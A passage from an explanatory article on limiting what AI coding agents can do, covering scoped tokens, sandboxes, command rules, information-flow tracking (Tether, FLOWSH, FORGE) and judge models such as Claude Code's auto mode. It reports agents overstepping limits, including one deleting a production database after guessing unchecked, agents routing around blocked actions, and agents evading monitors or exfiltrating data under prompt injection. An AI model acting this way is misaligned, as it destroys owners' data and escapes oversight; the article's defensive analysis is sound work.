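Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations, environments or resources. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer tokens for a single project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. The token the agent used gave access to the whole account. A token for staging alone would have kept the agent away from production. But Abdelwahab doesn't mention a token just for managing domains, so Crane may still be right that tokens couldn't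 be limited to particular operations.

Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Language models can produce plausible explanations after the fact, so this is weak evidence of why the agent acted. It does fit the rest of the story, in which nobody attacked the system and the agent was trying to finish a task.

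Several rules on resources could have prevented the deletion, but not the ones an owner would probably think of first.

| Rule | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|
| Forbid deleting files outside the project | No, because the database was on Railway's servers |
| Open only the project folder | Only if the token was stored outside that folder |
| Forbid reading the file with the token | Yes, but the owner had to know that the file mattered |
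| Allow only hosts that the task needs | Yes, unless the task needed Railway |
| Give the agent a token for staging only, and no access to the other | Yes |
| Have the server hold deletions for 48 hours | It wouldn't have stopped the request, but the owner could have undone it |

A command rule blocking the program that sent the request would have stopped that attempt, but the agent could have sent the same request with another program or a short script of its own.

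The limited token is the most dependable of these rules, because Railway's server applies it to every request that uses the token, whatever sends it. Zhou and Zhang state the general requirement as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy the owner approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything they allow to happen. The function α translates these effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. Crane's policy allowed the token to add and remove domains, but the token could also delete volumes, so it failed the test before the agent found it.

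### Files that nobody listed

Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if anyone there had known what it could do. So the file that held the token probably would not have been on a list of files to protect.

Refusing access by default blocks some of the files that nobody thought of, but not all. If D is the set of files that could do harm if the agent read them, and A is the set of files that the owner opened, the agent can still read

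D ∩ A

which would include a token left inside the project.

The owner can also make D smaller. Railway's newer server for AI tools has users sign in through the browser and choose which projects the tool can reach. Abdelwahab says the resulting tokens are short-lived and don't stay on the disk. The owner then has fewer files to remember, and an old copy of a token soon becomes useless.

Backups can have gaps too, including Git, which many developers rely on to restore what an agent deletes. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git doesn't track files the user has told it to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones, and that it keeps its history in an ordinary folder the agent can delete. A backup therefore needs to be somewhere the agent can't write. In the case of the 48,218 files, the agent also damaged the Git repository. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file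 names but no longer had the contents.

### Rules that someone switches off

An agent that can edit its own settings can remove a rule. Protecting the settings files deals with this, but the program that enforces the rules needs protection too. Anthropic tells users to install its sandbox runtime outside any folder the agent can write to. Rules also fail when a user accepts a retry outside the sandbox, which suspends all of the sandbox's rules.

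Rules can also be missing even though no one removed them. If the runtime finds no settings file, it starts with strict built-in limits, so Anthropic warns users that a clean start does not prove their own settings have loaded. If the file exists but contains an error, the runtime does not start, which is safer because the user finds out immediately. Users can check that their rules are working by having the agent try to read a harmless file that the rules forbid.

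In a company, rules often annoy people who didn't write them. Anthropic points out that storing a container configuration with a project doesn't force anyone to use it, because Claude Code also runs without the container. A company that wants to require a container has to control which software its employees can install. To require Claude Code's built-in sandbox, it can distribute settings centrally.

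Retries are harder to handle because the user may have a good reason to approve one. Even a narrow exception, such as Zed's permission for a single host or path, depends on the user's judgement about that host or path.

### What command rules still do well

A rule that names an object may be unable to distinguish between actions that differ only in what they do to it. For example, developers use `git push` to upload their changes to a shared repository. The server normally refuses a push that would discard changes already there, but a force push to the same repository overrides this refusal and can erase other people's work from the shared history.

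Let φ(a) be what a check can observe about an action a. The check can treat two actions differently only if φ gives different results for them. To a sandbox that controls hosts, both kinds of push look the same:

φ(push) = φ(force push) = (`git`, `github.com`, connect)

A rule on the command's text can tell a force push from an ordinary push, because a force push normally includes an extra option. The owner can let the agent make ordinary pushes freely and require approval for force pushes. An agent can get around this rule, as it can other command rules, but the rule works well enough when the agent uses the normal command and isn't trying to evade it.

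The agent that deleted PocketOS's database volume said its instructions told it never to run destructive Git commands, such as a force push, unless the user asked. It acknowledged that deleting the volume was far worse. A harness that enforced the rule exactly as written would have blocked a force push but allowed the deletion.

Command rules are also an easy way to catch honest mistakes. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell reads that character as the user's home directory unless the command marks it as plain text. The agent didn't mark it, and deleted the home directory. In another report, a mistake in the quotation marks caused an agent to delete an entire drive. A harness can use a few simple patterns to block commands that delete a home directory or the top of a drive. Hardly any legitimate task needs those commands,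 so the patterns cause few false alarms.

The program itself can make this kind of check, without guessing how the shell will read the line. Prisma makes database tools. Since version 6.15, its command-line tool has refused the most destructive commands when it detects that an agent is running it, until a person explicitly consents. Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* acknowledges that this isn't enough. An agent could still delete the data by connecting to the database directly.

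With a command rule, the harness can also tell the agent why an action was blocked, for example that a force push would erase shared history, and that it should ask the user first. A sandbox usually returns a bare error such as "permission denied", which the agent may mistake for a technical fault. *Why Command-Line Filters Can't Stop AI Agents*, a post on a personal blog, argues that an agent treats an unexplained refusal as an obstacle and tries again another way. But Lian, Tsai and colleagues found that recovery advice can backfire, so it is probably safer to state the reason and tell the agent to stop than to suggest alternatives.

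A sandbox may also stop a script halfway through, whereas the harness refuses a command before any of it runs. Programs don't always handle such failures well. Garfinkel found that several common programs request a reduction in their own permissions but don't check whether the request succeeded. If a sandbox blocks that request, the program keeps running with more permissions than its developers intended. Garfinkel recommends allowing such requests or stopping the program altogether.

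### Protection on the server

A server can tell a force push from an ordinary one more reliably than a command rule can, because it compares the incoming history with the one it already has. GitHub lets owners protect a branch, one line of a project's history, and then refuses force pushes to it. This protection works however the command is worded, and it also covers other people's agents and machines.

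| | Command rule | Protection on the server |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Commands sent through one harness | Every request to that server |
| How it identifies a force push | By the text of the command | By the changes that would disappear |
| Who can set it up | The agent's owner | Someone with control of the server, if the provider offers it |
| What can defeat it | Another wording or program | A credential that can change the protection |

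Server protection is the better choice for anything valuable, provided the agent's token can't turn it off. A command rule is also useful, because it can stop the mistake earlier and give the owner's own explanation. A command rule may be the only option when the provider offers no protection.

A provider can also protect one route to an object and leave another unprotected. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a different Railway customer lost a database volume through the API and asked to have it restored. A Railway employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the company's website, and that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Coding agents have the same fault when they enforce a file rule in their built-in tools but not in the shell.

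Railway has since extended the 48-hour period to deletions made through the API and has also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane had asked for a stricter safeguard, a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would stop a deletion before it began, but it would also interrupt the automated scripts many companies use to manage their servers. A delay lets those scripts run as before, but someone has to notice the loss within two days. That would have been enough time for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes.

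## What helps when the same file or host has both good and bad uses?

A server can detect a force push by comparing two histories, but it can't distinguish some harmful actions from normal ones. In the example from *Tether*, the agent uploads a status report to GitHub, copies a confidential inventory over it, and then repeats the same upload.

A rule against uploading the report, or against contacting GitHub, also blocks the harmless first upload. A rule against reading the inventory would prevent the leak, but the agent needs the inventory for checks on the owner's machine. A filter therefore has to track what the agent copies from the inventory.

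Denning (1976) pointed out in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* that most access controls govern immediate access to an object but not where the information can go afterwards. Information-flow control fills this gap by labeling data, passing the label on when a program copies or combines the data, and checking the label before a program writes the data somewhere or sends it out.

### Labels and how they combine

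The simplest confidentiality labels are public and secret. Information may move from a public file to a secret one, but not the other way. In symbols,

A ⊑ B

means that information labelled A may flow into a place labelled B. Denning argues that this relation has to be transitive. If a program may copy a file to a second place and from there to a third, forbidding a direct copy to the third place achieves nothing.

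Data that a program makes from several sources gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the lowest label that all of them may flow into. The join of public and secret is secret. A program may combine data labelled A₁ to Aₙ and write the result to a place labelled B only if

A₁ ⊔ A₂ ⊔ … ⊔ Aₙ ⊑ B

Labels for trust follow the same rules, with untrusted as the higher label, so mixing trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) combines the two scales into four labels, from trusted and public at the bottom to untrusted and secret at the top. An agent with the top label has read both a secret and text an attacker may have written, which is the combination an attacker needs to steal the secret by prompt injection.

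A confidentiality label can also list the people or hosts that may read the data. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses labels of this kind, and the join of several labels keeps only the readers on every list. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one file, and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read something made from both.

For the key in `.env`, the list could contain the owner and the online service the key belongs to. The project's tests could then read the key and use it to call that service, but couldn't send it to any other host. A rule that forbids reading `.env` would make those tests fail.

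### The two uploads, step by step

Sistla and colleagues label the inventory sensitive and all other files public. Their simplified rule allows an upload of file f only if

σ(f) ⊑ public

where σ(f) is the current label of f.

| Step | Change in labels | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | None | Allow, because the report is public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | The report becomes sensitive | Allow, because no rule restricts this copy |
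| Upload the report again | None | Refuse, because the report is sensitive |

The report's label changes with its contents, which Denning calls dynamic binding. With static binding, the report would stay labeled public and the system would have to refuse the copy. Refusing would also prevent the leak, but it would interfere with work that never leaves the machine.

The agent might copy the inventory to a temporary file and then to the report. Each copy keeps the label, so the same rule still blocks the upload. A report made from a public template stays public, so the agent can upload it.

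A rule that searches a log of past actions has more trouble with such chains. Sistla and colleagues show this with Dogwood, a rule language from Amazon Web Services that keeps a log but no labels. Each chain of copies needs its own pattern. If there are m kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to k copies takes

m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. With three kinds of action and chains of up to four copies, that is 120 patterns, and a chain of five gets past all of them. A single broad rule could block the upload of any file written after someone read the inventory, but it would also block the report made from the public template.

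The agent could also read the inventory and type parts of it into a new file. Tether therefore keeps a label for the agent's context, which is the text the model works from. This label rises whenever a program that has read a labelled file prints something, because the output goes back to the model. The fuller version of the upload rule, leaving aside a list of approved hosts, is

context ⊔ σ(f) ⊑ public

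In the example, once a local check has read the inventory and printed even "no errors", the context is sensitive, and the agent can't upload a harmless report to GitHub. Tether's current rules never lower the context label, so the owner would have to have the agent upload the report before running the checks, or add an explicit way to lower a label. Sistla and colleagues say this would be easy to add, but their tests didn't need it. Adding GitHub to the approved hosts wouldn't help, because the rule would then allow the leak too.

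### How Tether finds out where data went

Labels are useful only if the system tracks which data went where. Tether, from researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities, does this using the system calls it records during each command's trial run.

1. Tether works out which process started which, and lists the files that each process has read.
2. It turns the system calls into abstract actions. If a process has read one file and then writes to another, Tether treats this as a copy. If the process sends something to the network, Tether treats it as an upload of every file the process has read.
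3. It forwards a network request only if the policy allows everything the command has done so far. It keeps the file changes if the policy allows all the actions, and otherwise discards them.

The second step assumes that anything a program reads could affect what it writes, because system calls don't show which bytes of a file influenced the output. A program that reads a secret and writes only the date still produces a file labelled secret. A search through every folder opens the secret files too, so Tether treats the agent as having read them.

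Even this caution can still miss some leaks. Denning describes a program that sets b to zero only if a is zero. If b was not zero before, anyone who then reads b learns whether a is zero, even if the program left b unchanged. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that Tether can't guarantee control over such implicit flows.

The policy is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The test policy has 24 rules, and Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of it. One is that data labelled secret never enters the agent's context, provided none was there at the start. Another is that such data never reaches a host outside the local network. The properties hold for any sequence of allowed actions, however long. A language model wrote the proofs, but Lean checks every step and rejects invalid ones.

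This kind of checking could have helped the owner of the research code, whose command rules for a directory and a file didn't match. But the proofs cover only the abstract actions, not whether Tether translates every system call correctly or whether the owner labelled the right files. A forgotten backup of a key would get the default label, which is public in the test policy.

### What Tether caught, and what the test left out

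Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two collections, MonitoringBenchHonest for system administration and LinuxArena for software engineering. The agent did only its assigned task in some sessions and also carried out a harmful side task in others. Tether blocked all 344 harmful sessions within its scope and raised false alarms in 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%.

Some of those false alarms seem reasonable. The agent did something the task didn't mention in 57 of the 74 sessions, editing a protected system file in 50 and contacting a host in seven. In the other 17, it read secret or sensitive files, often through a broad search. An owner might want Tether to ask about the first two kinds of action instead of refusing them.

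The perfect score should be treated with more caution, because Sistla and colleagues fitted the shared rules to the same benchmarks. They used a language model to draft the policy, tried each draft on benchmark sessions, and revised it until it no longer blocked too much. A new owner's first policy would probably do worse. They did set each task's labels and permitted hosts from the description of the harmless task, without using information about the attack. In a separate test, an agent told to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts at first and in none after three rounds of repairs.

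"In scope" covers only sessions in which every action ran in the foreground and had effects that Tether can model. This excludes background processes, database queries, and sessions that depended on services the researchers couldn't imitate. Tether decrypts secure web traffic only for the imitation services in the tests, so using it on a real network would take more work.

The most important harm that guarding files, hosts and secrets misses is harm that depends on what the content means. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit a program can insert a subtle flaw without touching a forbidden file or leaking a secret. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the MonitoringBenchHonest sessions and 22.1% of the LinuxArena sessions in this part of their analysis needed a person or a language model to judge the content. These seem to be shares of the leftover sessions that they could replay,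 not of the whole collections.

A stricter policy could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% by blocking all background processes and database access. But it would also block plenty of ordinary programming that uses a database or a background server.

### FLOWSH and three ordinary sandboxes

FLOWSH, from researchers at Microsoft and two other institutions, also runs commands in isolation and tracks labels, but it uses one label for the whole command. It starts with the label of the agent's context and joins the label of every file the command opens and every host it contacts. Kim and colleagues write this as

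ℓ(command) = ℓ(context) ⊔ ℓ(files) ⊔ ℓ(hosts)

(If the agent passes hidden values to the command, their labels are joined too.) All the output and every file the command changes get the final label. FLOWSH stores this label with the file, so it survives a restart and applies under any of the file's names, including hard links that path rules can miss.

FLOWSH can hold back file changes until the command ends and then ask the user about all of them together. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. If the policy forbids a request, the agent can ask the user to allow it in a later command.

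In the tests, FLOWSH allowed a network request if the command had only trusted inputs or if the destination was allowed to read the data. An attacker's web page therefore couldn't make the agent send a secret to a new host. But the policy would allow an agent that had read nothing untrusted to upload the inventory by mistake, which is a serious gap for an owner who worries mainly about eager agents. Kim and colleagues note that removing the trusted-input condition closes this gap but leads to more approval requests and fewer completed tasks.

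FLOWSH was compared with three sandboxes. The lax one allowed everything. The standard one followed Claude Code's own settings, which limited writing to the project and temporary folders and network access to common development hosts. The strict one made all files read-only and allowed network access only to package repositories. A simpler version of information-flow control, which treats all shell output as untrusted and secret, was also tested.

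The attacks came from 11 office and programming tasks in which the agent had to read something untrusted, such as an email or a GitHub issue. As a worst case, Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled everything the model wrote once it had read the attacker's text. They measured usefulness on 17 such tasks without attacks and on Terminal-Bench, a separate set of 89 shell tasks, running each task three times. This table shows the results when nobody was available to approve anything.

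| Defence | Successful attacks | Office and programming tasks completed | Terminal-Bench tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 51 of 51 | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 3 of 39 | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 0 of 39 | 47.1% | 2.2% |
| Simple flow control | 0 of 32 | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| FLOWSH | 0 of 40 | 58.8% | 61.8% |

The totals for attacks differ because Kim and colleagues counted only runs in which the attacker's text reached the model.

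FLOWSH was as safe as the strict sandbox in this test and far more useful. Its advantage over the standard sandbox is less clear, because the standard sandbox completed more tasks of both kinds, and the three successful attacks on it were repeats of one attack that overwrote a code editor's settings file.

However, the choice of attacks probably made the standard sandbox look better than it is. All the attacks that stole data sent it to the attacker's own server, which isn't on a list of common development hosts. None sent it to GitHub, which is on the list and where an attacker can have an account. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the standard sandbox doesn't prevent leaks over the network. A test in which attacks send stolen data to permitted hosts would better measure the problem of the two uploads.

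FLOWSH had difficulty almost entirely with tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data. Without an approver, it completed 6 of 27 runs of these tasks and all 24 runs of other tasks. Comparing a private design document with papers from the web is a normal task for an agent, but it produces the label that the policy treats as dangerous.

An approver helps when the same file or host has both good and bad uses. With an approver who never made a mistake, FLOWSH completed 88.2% of the office and programming tasks and 67.8% of Terminal-Bench, making 1.2 and 0.4 requests per completed task, respectively. The lax sandbox, which made a request before every shell command, needed 6.7 and 9.7 requests per completed task. In 39 of 45 attacks, FLOWSH's first request was about the attack itself, so the approver had seen no harmless requests before it.

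FLOWSH slows the agent moderately. A shell command took between 0.4 and 1 second, compared with less than 0.1 second in the lax sandbox, and whole tasks took 17% to 34% longer. A bigger obstacle for programmers may be that FLOWSH stops every process when a command ends, so the agent can't start a web server with one command and test it with the next.

### How much the choice of rule matters

The rule that uses the labels can matter as much as the tracking. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) built a monitor called FORGE that tracks which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. In their example, sending an email is safe if the text depends only on a public document, but may be unsafe if it depends on both a sensitive file and an untrusted one.

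FORGE blocks an email to an outsider only if both conditions hold. On the AgentDojo benchmark, adding such a policy to a defence that repeats the user's request to the model cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed when not under attack from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter information-flow policy was about equally secure, but the agents completed only 33.2% of tasks under it. So a good rule can recover much of the usefulness lost under a stricter one, though not all of it.

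FORGE tracks calls to tools whose effects are known in advance. It would need something like Tether's tracing to follow data through an arbitrary shell command.

### Letting a model judge the effect

A harness can use a second model to check whether an action is acceptable, instead of tracking labels. The owner then doesn't have to label anything, and the check can take the user's request into account. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. It became the starting mode on three plans in August 2026 and, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), on every plan by 12 November.

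Auto mode allows some actions without review by the judge, including file reads and edits to project files with the built-in tools. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the judge unless one of the user's narrower rules already allows them. The judge first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if uncertain. If the answer is to block, a second stage reasons about the case before the final decision.

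Anthropic published error rates for both stages in March 2026.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actions tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

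In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, if a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the judge might treat this as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the judge's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

In the two-upload example, the judge sees the earlier commands and could connect the copy with the second upload. But it doesn't see tool outputs, so it would have to recognise the inventory as confidential from its name or something the user wrote. It would also miss a copy made inside a build script that was already in the project.

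Since March, Anthropic has given the judge more facts about the resources involved. It now checks whether the destination of a `git push` is public, private or trusted, because the same push can be routine or a leak depending on where the code goes. Before a Git command that could discard work, it checks which changes are uncommitted. Sending secrets or code to an outside destination is now in a category the judge should never approve, even if the user asks.

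### The comparison with human reviewers

A judging model can make mistakes and still be better than the person it replaces. Anthropic reported in March that users approve 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. These approval rates alone don't prove that people are careless, because most prompts are about harmless commands.

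Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what.

Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved, but missed six that the testers refused. Testers also became less attentive during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

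The difference is too large to dismiss, even though Anthropic sells the product. But the testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had less to lose than an owner would. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas the judge has most trouble with actions the user may or may not have consented to. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

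Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who choose auto mode may do different work. Apollo Research also tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

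OpenAI's judge instead takes the user's place when Codex needs approval to go beyond its sandbox (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). According to OpenAI, it approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, and sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode. It doesn't review actions that the sandbox already allows, so if GitHub is a permitted host, it wouldn't review the second upload.

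### Tether against auto mode

Sistla and colleagues ran a version of auto mode on the same sessions as Tether, first with its default instructions and then with Tether's policy and labels added.

| | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

The judge was less likely to block harmless work when it had the policy, but it applied the rules inconsistently and sometimes allowed requests to hosts that weren't on the list. It could also give different verdicts on the same session. With either set of instructions, it missed attacks hidden in scripts.

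The Tether paper made this comparison under conditions that favoured its own system. It used only sessions that Tether can model and a policy refined on these benchmarks. It also tested an open-source version of auto mode with Claude Sonnet 5, not the product itself. Even so, the results for LinuxArena were close. With the policy, the judge caught 143 of 145 harmful sessions there and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones, compared with 5.0% for Tether. An owner who cares most about avoiding interruptions might reasonably prefer the judge for such work.

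Neither method deals with harmful code in a file that the agent is allowed to edit, so the owner still has to read the code. Such an edit breaks none of Tether's rules, and auto mode allows edits within the project without sending them to its judge, because people can review them later in the project's history.

### Telling the judge what it may allow

A judge can also fail because nobody has told it the limits of the task. Whether an action is acceptable may depend on a permission that isn't in the command. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may issue a refund only until someone revokes its authority to do so.

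In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the judges in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on tasks such as deleting old files and cancelling jobs. The judges approved 54% to 93% of the actions that went beyond the task's limits. Claude Code's judge approved 13 of 24.

The judges had no way to know most of these limits. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments without saying whose files to delete, and the benchmark counted deleting a colleague's files as an error. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the output of any tool. The high error rates therefore reflect vague requests at least as much as poor judgement.

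Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to set limits, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to a certain component. The judges now approved 8–26% of the same actions, compared with 67–92% in a repeat of the original test. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. Switching to a stronger model had brought no such improvement. When the agents repeated the tasks with the added sentence, they proposed no actions beyond the limits in 384 runs.

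That sentence is a resource rule in plain English. A judge can apply such a rule when no sandbox has a setting for it, for example when the rule depends on who owns a file on a remote service, but the judge will sometimes be wrong.

A filter could also use labels to decide the routine cases and pass only the doubtful ones to a person or a model, with a note of which data would go where. Kim and colleagues suggest this for FLOWSH, but they haven't yet tested whether the note leads to better decisions.
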